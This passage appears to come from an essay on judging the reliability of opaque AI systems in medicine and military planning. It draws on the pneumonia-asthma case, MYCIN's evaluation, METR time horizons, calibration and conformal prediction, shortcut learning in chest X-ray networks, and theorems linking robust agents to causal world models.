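The best-known test of London's position is a mid-1990s pneumonia study, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, revisited in 2015. The original researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, neural networks had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

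The researchers nevertheless rejected the neural networks as too risky for patients. Another of their systems learned readable rules, and one of these was that people with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Nobody found the rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that if the weaker system had learned it, the networks had too.

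An invented example shows how such a prediction could be accurate and the advice deadly. Suppose that 1,000 patients with asthma go to intensive care and 50 die, while 110 of every 1,000 other patients die. A model that gives the two groups risks of 5 and 11 percent is exactly right. If the hospital then sends its low-risk patients home, the patients with asthma lose the treatment that made their risk low, and perhaps 200 of them die. The model estimated the risk of death *under the care that doctors were already giving*. The decision to admit someone depends on a different quantity:

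> Benefit of admission = risk of death if sent home − risk of death if admitted

For the patients with asthma, this is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points, so they have a great deal to gain from admission.

An ordinary test would not reveal this problem. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others from the same dataset. The asthma pattern was in both groups, so learning it improved a model's score. Removing it should make the advice safer but lower the test score a little. In his lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes a model with this pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model predicts who will die under normal care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor needs to know how her choice of treatment will change the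 outcome.

London replies that the model was not biased, because it correctly estimated risk under standard practice. It could even have been useful for finding patients who needed more than standard care. It would have been a mistake, however, to use it for a causal question that could not be answered from its data. His remedy is to work out which judgments the data can support, validate those decisions and restrict the system to them. He adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

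He is right about the mistake, but the remedy is difficult. Fuller records would help only if they included enough patients with asthma who did not go to intensive care, and doctors may have kept those patients out because their illness was mild. Validating the admission advice would take a trial in which doctors acted on it. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. The original researchers were planning a clinical trial, and they excluded the neural networks because people with medical knowledge had seen one alarming rule. Someone has to judge a system safe enough to test before anyone can measure how well its advice works.

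The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. That example was a guess, but the general concern proved reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on the old records, it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The earlier researchers had missed both patterns despite having readable models of their own, so being able to inspect a model does not guarantee that anyone will spot its faults.

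### Trials of drugs and trials of models

London argues that medicine should judge models as it judges drugs. Grote doubts that the comparison holds after a trial ends. If a drug trial included the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often assume the effect will carry over to other hospitals, although philosophers dispute how far this is justified. A model's performance may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, where staff might use different cameras or label data differently. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but, at a hospital in Thailand, could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

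London can fairly answer that he asked for tests on varied data and for continuing audits. But these requirements make reliability harder to establish than the comparison with drugs suggests, because each hospital may have to check the system again.

Another difficulty is that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to accurate decisions. Hatherley and colleagues argue that benefits to patients depend on how doctors and patients respond to the output, and that a less accurate system which doctors can interpret may sometimes do more good. They reverse London's phrase and suggest that preferring accurate black boxes might itself be a lethal prejudice. Buijsman gives an example from outside medicine. People trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was 86 percent accurate, largely because they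 usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed with them.

This is a serious objection to choosing a system by its accuracy alone. It mostly doesn't apply to London's full standard, because a trial that measures patients' outcomes would include the effect of doctors ignoring good advice. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. But he doubts that this will happen easily when a person can only accept or reject the output.

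### Reasons owed to the patient

A different objection is that people are entitled to an explanation of decisions that affect them, however good the system's results are on average. A patient whom the hospital sends home, for example, may believe that she is entitled to know why. Buijsman brings together several philosophers who defend such a claim. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests, both when they plan how to get what they want from an institution and when they challenge its mistakes. Vaassen is concerned with people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, and Lazar with whether those who hold power over others exercise it legitimately.

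One reply is that institutions can publish a system's aims, performance and biases without explaining how it works inside. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to the system as a whole. It would not help a patient who accepts the system but believes it got her case wrong. Durán and Jongsma reply that a doctor needs to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm ranked them. In their view, patients lose autonomy when they have no choice of treatment, and an opaque system can still offer a ranked list of options with their risks.

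The pneumonia case shows that an explanation also has to give a good reason for the decision. "We are sending you home because you have asthma" might describe the model's behaviour perfectly, but it would be a terrible reason. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. Swartout had asked for both, but Hatherley and colleagues complain that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explanation.

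Buijsman proposes that the *decision* must be explainable, even if the system is not. He would avoid using opaque systems to produce a near-final decision for a person to check, but would allow them in supporting roles. For example, a system might flag an abnormal test result that a doctor had overlooked, and she could then explain her decision by citing that result. This division of labour seems sensible where it is possible, but it would not help much with a system like dose-AI, whose output is the treatment. A doctor who had just followed the system might also invent her reasons afterwards.

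### The price of a readable model

London's charge of lethal prejudice depends on readable models being less accurate. Caruana and colleagues tested this with a type of model that adds up a separate risk score for each fact about the patient. Doctors can view each score as a graph, such as risk by age, and remove or redraw any graph that looks wrong. A fuller version also scores selected pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The researchers compared both versions with other methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

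| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate scores | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Separate scores plus pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The fuller readable model scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other task. The comparison did not include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk abstract about the same work, reports that the readable model matched the best ones from the original study. The model for the larger task had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read easily, so the researchers explained individual predictions through the terms that mattered most for each patient. Buijsman cites several other studies that found no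 clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

The data in this comparison were all tables of facts with a medical meaning, such as age and blood pressure. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. Grote observes that nearly all recent breakthroughs in medical machine learning have come from deep learning, and he doubts that very simple models are feasible for image tasks. He has more hope for hybrids, such as a neural network for mammograms that copies how radiologists reason from earlier cases. The charge of lethal prejudice is therefore weak for tabular records, where a hospital can often use a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy, and stronger for images.

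London also gives a warning that does not depend on accuracy, which is that a readable model may encourage people to mistake its associations for causes and to use it for decisions that nobody has validated. For example, the graph for asthma was as easy to read as any in the pneumonia model, and a reader who knew nothing about hospitals could have taken it as evidence that patients with asthma were safe to send home.

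## What a test record shows about reliability

London wanted hospitals to choose medical systems mainly by careful tests, so the strength of his position depends on what those tests can show. Predicting a future success rate from a past record requires three assumptions. The cases must be independent, so that getting one right does not make the next more likely to be right. They must come from the range of cases the system will handle in use. The people who marked the answers must have had a sound standard. Even if all three assumptions hold, the number of cases limits what anyone can conclude.

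### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a fairly bad system will sometimes have a clean record by luck. Statisticians usually ask which failure rates would make such luck rarer than one in twenty. The borderline rate satisfies:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* cases with no failures, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

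In MYCIN's 1979 evaluation, the drugs it recommended covered every treatable pathogen in all ten meningitis cases. With so few cases, the exact 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 26 percent. A program that missed the pathogen in a quarter of such cases would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Ten cases are also too few to show that MYCIN was more reliable than the faculty members who missed a pathogen in one case.

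A majority of the specialists approved MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, a rate with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's developers recall that they had wanted majority approval in at least 90 percent of cases before anyone used the program on patients. Because the interval includes 90 percent, the test doesn't rule out that MYCIN met that standard.

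Each prescriber's 80 ratings came from eight specialists who judged the same ten prescriptions, so a single unlucky case could give MYCIN eight bad ratings at once. Treating the ratings as 80 independent trials would therefore make the interval around MYCIN's 65 percent approval too narrow, at about 54 to 75 percent. The ten cases were also deliberately difficult, so MYCIN might have done better on ordinary patients.

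### Very low failure rates

For some uses, 3,000 clean cases would be far too few. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to directly test a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

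Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe who starts out knowing nothing about a program. If it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is:

> *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Prior confidence helps only if it is very strong. Someone who needs a program that typically runs for a million hours before failing, but tests it for only a thousand, has to more or less believe it is that reliable before the test begins.

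Engineers outside software can have good grounds for such a belief, because they often have a well-tested theory of how a design behaves and can build it to withstand more stress than it will meet. Software usually can't be given a similar safety margin, because a small difference in input can produce a completely different result. This gives some support to the demand for understanding, which London's medical examples don't address. If a required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, the rest of the case has to come from knowledge of how the system works, which nobody has for an opaque system.

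A developer's past successes are not enough to establish reliability either, although Durán and Jongsma count earlier implementations as evidence of it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* projects, all successful, someone with no other information should give the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of success. Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. This calculation assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure the resemblance.

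Repairing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and found that increasing the testing nearly twelvefold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that often cause errors show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so MYCIN's developers recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change. Rerunning them shows whether a revision has spoiled answers that used to be right, but not whether it has caused new mistakes on cases outside the library.

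Most decision support does not need a failure rate as low as an airliner's. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, but such levels may be enough where people doing the same job often make mistakes. Ashmore (2014), of the British government's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

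Decision support also has an advantage in testing speed. Butler and Finelli's enormous test times apply to systems such as flight controls, which handle about ten inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process one in a tenth of a second on a test bench, showing that it meets the same requirement takes 1.32 years of testing instead of a million. A planning tool could process stored cases at roughly that rate. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone also has to check whether each answer is correct. For a recommended route, that is likely to take far longer than running the software.

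### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Suppose a system makes errors in 1 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, and that one case in ten is unfamiliar when people use it. Its overall error rate is:

> 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

A test made up of familiar cases measures only the 1 percent error rate on those cases. With 100,000 familiar cases, the developers could estimate that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point but would still underestimate the error rate in use by a factor of almost six. About 85 percent of the errors in use would come from the unfamiliar tenth of cases that the test left out.

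Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of the cases that occur in use. They noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure an environment's demands well enough to calculate one site's reliability from another's.

In the earlier route example, the staff could look up which days had floods and report two figures instead of one. Separating the results this way is harder when nobody knows what makes a case unfamiliar. Test designers can only include the conditions they have thought of. A large random sample from actual use would avoid this problem, but it may not exist before the system goes into service.

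### The success rate that a task requires

Tests of current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, show that the difficulty of the tasks they can handle depends heavily on the success rate a user needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and defines its 80 percent horizon in the same way. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the model may finish them much faster.

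For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic developed in early 2026, the two figures are far apart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives about 16 hours at 50 percent, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours at 80 percent. Marcus objects that a 50 percent standard does not address reliable performance at all. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, and with these two rounded values the curve is very simple:

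> odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of task

At 4 hours the odds of success are 4 to 1, or an 80 percent success rate. A user who needs 90 percent has to keep to tasks of under two hours, and one who needs 99 percent to tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

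The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Shortening tasks within that range would then improve a model's reliability less than the formula implies.

The long horizons are uncertain too. METR warns that the tasks behind these figures can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where it would fail. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50 percent horizons of recent models, some by up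 to a fifth.

A 50 percent success rate can also come from an agent succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Six attempts at one task are therefore much weaker evidence of overall reliability than one attempt at each of six tasks. This pattern could help users, because consistent failures are easier to avoid than random ones if someone can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail.

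METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and that few require careful use of a limited resource, both differences from real work that METR itself lists. Naam contrasts the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies, where models reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and they may take up to ten times as long as a specialist who already knows the work. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

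METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving quickly but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A commander choosing between plans should therefore be cautious about relying on a success rate from software tasks, even the 80 percent one.

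### Confidence and referral

A system with a mixed record is more useful if it can indicate which of its answers are doubtful. Its stated confidence should therefore be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated planning tool gives routes a 90 percent chance of success, about nine in ten of them succeed.

Calibration is not sufficient, though. The tool in the earlier example was right on 88 percent of journeys overall but only half of those during floods. If it had rated every route at 88 percent, it would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole record, but its ratings would not have shown that its routes were less reliable during floods. Ratings of 97.5 percent for dry days and 50 percent for floods would have been equally well calibrated and more useful.

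With informative ratings, the system can abstain, which means declining to recommend and handing the case to a person. Following a recommendation has an expected cost equal to the chance of error times the cost of an error. Referral is worthwhile when it costs less than this:

> refer the case when the chance of error exceeds the cost of referral ÷ the cost of error

If consulting the engineer delays the column by an hour and taking the wrong road does as much harm as a 20-hour delay, the commander should consult the engineer when the tool's chance of error is above 1/20, or 5 percent. She should therefore follow the tool in dry weather, when its chance of error is 2.5 percent, and ask the engineer during floods. If a wrong road would delay the column by only 90 minutes, she should follow the tool even during floods.

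The rule assumes the engineer is always right. If she is sometimes wrong, the commander should compare the threshold with how much asking her reduces the chance of error. Asking her is of little use if floods cause her to make mistakes as often as the tool does.

Referral could remove most of the errors in the mixture example. Suppose the system recognises 80 percent of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. It then refers 12.5 percent of all cases, and its error rate on the rest falls from 5.9 to about 2.1 percent. But referral requires the system's confidence to be reliable on unfamiliar cases, which a test is most likely to omit. If the system is as confident in these cases as in familiar ones, it refers almost none of them. MYCIN failed in this way when it prescribed for cholera without warning.

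Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. In a simple version, the developers take 99 past cases with known answers and score how badly the true answer fitted the system's prediction in each. They sort the scores from best fit to worst and use the 90th as a cutoff. For a new case, the system lists every answer that fits at least that well.

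The guarantee holds because, if the new case is drawn in the same way as the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the best 90, in which case the list includes the true answer. This works for any model, although a bad model tends to produce long lists. A long list is a reason to refer the case, because a list that includes both roads does not settle the choice.

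The 90 percent is an average over all cases. In the mixture example, lists that contained the right answer in 94.4 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones would meet it. The counting argument also depends on the old and new cases being interchangeable. If the developers collected their 99 cases in a dry season and the tool is now used during floods, the true answers may fit much worse than before. Their scores are then no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the guarantee fails. Developers can sometimes correct for a change by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, but they have to know how the cases have changed and have some relevant old ones.

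### When there is no agreed right answer

All these calculations need someone to mark answers as right or wrong. MYCIN's developers decided to count it as correct if it agreed with experts, even if the experts turned out to be wrong. They had considered judging its prescriptions by patient outcomes or by the organism the laboratory finally found, but rejected both. A patient can die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a poor one, and the organism may be a rare one that no expert would have expected from the facts available at the time.

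This standard is fair to a decision made with limited information, but it depends on the experts agreeing. In the meningitis study, two specialists picked at random gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 percent of the time. Since the specialists accepted slightly over half of all prescriptions, random verdicts would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, ten for each case, fewer than two-thirds of the specialists agreed on a verdict. The developers looked for explanations, such as rival schools of thought or differences in strictness, but found none that accounted for much of the disagreement.

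Such disagreement makes it hard to tell good advice from bad. If the specialists had split evenly on every prescription, everyone from the student to the professors would have scored about 40 out of 80. A system's score from expert raters also means little unless the same raters have also scored human experts. The developers' 90 percent target for majority approval was probably unrealistic, because even the Stanford faculty reached 70 to 80 percent at best.

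Specialists also rejected prescriptions identical to their own 15 times, and 22 times they gave different verdicts on identical prescriptions for the same patient, probably because the forms also showed the doses, which they were supposed to ignore. In MYCIN's earlier evaluations, the judges knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to apply stricter criteria to it. The 1979 study concealed the source, which removes that bias, and panels that score military plans can do the same.

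Even with concealment, agreement is a flawed standard, because if a system noticed something that most experts miss, they would rate its better advice as an error. Only outcomes could show that the system was right, and a single outcome is weak evidence. A road that gets columns through nine times in ten will still sometimes lead one into an ambush. Luck tends to even out over many cases. But to detect reliably that one road succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent, the staff would need to randomly assign about 60 columns to each while conditions on both roads stayed the same.

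## Whether reliability under changed conditions requires a causal model

A system's performance on cases unlike those in its test depends on what it learned to rely on. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Such a system scores well while the cue and the right answer occur together but fails when they no longer do.

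A causal model should help a system stay reliable when conditions change, because the system can use it to work out which patterns will still hold after a given change. Two theorems published since 2024 show that, under certain assumptions, an agent must learn such a model to do well across enough changes or goals. Much ordinary decision support does not meet those assumptions.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

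In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

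A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on the Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) and the NIH patients alone (0.733) than on the two groups combined, probably because recognising the hospital could help it on the combined group. Most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861.

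A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

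Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia networks use this information by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
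| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could partly reflect other differences. Mount Sinai's labels were more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia, and Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 cases. Networks trained at just one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained.

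Building a separate system for each hospital would not necessarily remove shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell every time whether an image came from the emergency department or the wards. The two had different pneumonia rates, so a system could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

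Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at a new hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. A network that had learned to detect the tube could do well wherever doctors use chest tubes, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Much the same happened when researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published studies took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals, and using data from a single region did not prevent a similar loss. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional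 Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still found cues to where each image came from, even after large age differences were removed and the images were cropped to the lungs. Roberts and colleagues, in a review cited by *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, judged that such models had no potential clinical use because of flawed methods and biases.

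These networks are several years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The networks still show that a shortcut can raise a test score and that removing known shortcuts may leave others in place.

### Radio silence

In war, an opponent may control the cue and, unlike the hospitals, have reason to deceive. Suppose a military staff finds that the enemy's radios fell silent in 90 percent of its withdrawals and in 10 percent of other cases, and that withdrawals and other cases are equally common. In 100 withdrawals and 100 other cases, the radios would fall silent 100 times, 90 of them during withdrawals. A system trained on this record would assign withdrawal a probability of 0.9 when the radios fall silent, and it would be well calibrated.

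Then the enemy learns to switch off its radios while staying where it is, until 80 percent of the other cases are silent too. There are now 90 silences with a withdrawal and 80 without, so the probability falls to 90/170, or about 0.53. If *f* is the rate of silence when the enemy is not withdrawing, then:

> probability of withdrawal given silence = 0.9 / (0.9 + *f*)

A system that has learned only the association will keep reporting 0.9 until it gets new data from occasions when the staff thought the enemy had left and could check whether it had.

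Now suppose a system represents *why* silence and withdrawal go together, which is that a unit has to pack up its radios before it can move. If the staff captures an order telling units to feign silence in most other cases, this system can raise *f* to 0.8, leave the rest of the model alone and calculate a 0.53 probability of withdrawal without any new cases. It can also suggest other effects of a withdrawal to look for. If trucks head for the rear in 80 percent of withdrawals and 10 percent of other cases, whether or not the radios are silent, then seeing both trucks and silence raises the probability back to 0.9.

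A causal model can also be used to predict the effect of an intervention, such as whether jamming the enemy's radios would make its units withdraw. Jamming would not work if units go silent because they are packing up. But the same record would also fit units that have standing orders to fall back when they lose radio contact, in which case jamming would work. The staff cannot tell which explanation is right by counting how often silence and withdrawal coincide, however many past cases it collects. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example of mistaking an association for a cause. An agent pulls a lever that operates a door, and the state of the door determines both the agent's reward and whether a light is on. An agent that learns only associations is likely to treat the light as a cause of the reward.

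The causal system still lacks information on whether the enemy has started feigning, or how often. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes one way to handle such uncertainty, which is to keep a joint belief about the situation and which rules are in force. (A POMDP is a planning problem in which the agent sees only clues to the true situation.) Suppose the staff thinks the enemy is equally likely to be feigning at the 80 percent rate or behaving as before. One silence then implies a 67 percent chance of withdrawal. It also raises from 50 to 63 percent the chance that the enemy has started feigning, because silence is more common when it feigns.

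The causal model does not supply the initial 50 percent, which has to come from another source. The calculation also leaves out tricks that nobody listed, such as sending some empty trucks to the rear, which an enemy clever enough to feign silence may well do.

### Recovering causes from an agent's choices

The radio example shows that a causal model can help a system stay reliable when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that does well across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its internal design.

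Their agent makes a single decision in an environment made up of a network of variables, where the probability of each variable depends on its direct causes. The agent observes some of these variables, chooses, and receives a score that depends on its choice and the state of the environment. Labelling an X-ray fits this description. They assume that the decision does not alter any part of the environment that affects the score, and that no single decision is best under all conditions.

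They treat a distribution shift as an intervention, an outside change to one or more variables. An intervention might fix a variable at some value, add a constant to it or reverse it. They also allow mixtures, in which chance determines which of several interventions takes place. The agent receives a description of the intervention and has to respond to it without retraining. How well it does is measured by its regret:

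> regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy

If the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal network behind the score in almost all environments. This includes which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but never their average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find low-regret decisions.

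The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose, for example, that a tool chooses between a river road, which scores 10 if dry and 0 if flooded, and a hill road, which always scores 6. A researcher knows these scores and wants to learn how rain affects flooding. She can describe conditions to the tool and see which road it picks, but she cannot ask it for a forecast.

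1. She tells it that heavy rain has fallen, and it picks the hill road.
2. She tells it that engineers are keeping the river road dry, and it picks the river road.
3. She describes a lottery. With probability *q* there is heavy rain, and otherwise the engineers keep the road dry. She raises *q* from zero until the tool switches to the hill road, which happens at *q* = 0.5.
4. At that point the two roads must have equal expected scores. If *p* is the chance that heavy rain floods the river road, then 10 × (1 − 0.5*p*) = 6, so *p* is 0.8.

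She then repeats the procedure for dry weather, this time using a lottery between no rain and a deliberately flooded road. If the tool switches at *q* = 2/3, the chance of flooding without rain is 0.1. The two chances differ, so she has learned that rain affects flooding using only the tool's choice of roads.

If we allow the tool a regret of up to half a point, it may switch a little too early or too late. A switch at *q* = 0.5 then shows only that *p* lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Richens and Everitt ran a similar procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how the accuracy of the recovered network depended on regret.

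Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions across many such moves, she has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

People often cite Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 to argue that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a fixed rule. That rule could be to take the same action in every situation, which hardly counts as a model.

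### Longer goals and more accurate models

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment's rules fixed and vary the agent's goals. A goal can be a series of subgoals, such as reaching a place, taking an action there and then returning. It can also be a choice between several such series. The number of subgoals, *n*, is the goal's depth. The agent's failure rate, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent reaches a goal half the time, an agent with *δ* = 10 percent reaches it at least 45 percent of the time.

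A world model here is a set of estimated probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation. If the true probability of some outcome is *P*, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices satisfies:

> error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For an action that works 80 percent of the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest error in the recovered probability |
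|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 19 percentage points |
| 101 | 10% | 6 percentage points |
| 101 | 50% | 8 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 90% | 6 percentage points |

The length of the goals matters a great deal. An agent that fails nine times in ten on very long goals must have learned a model about as accurate as that of an agent that usually succeeds on goals a tenth as long. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a 1 percent probability, the limit on the model's error for depth 101 and a 10 percent failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore have that record and have learned nothing about a rare outcome such as an ambush.

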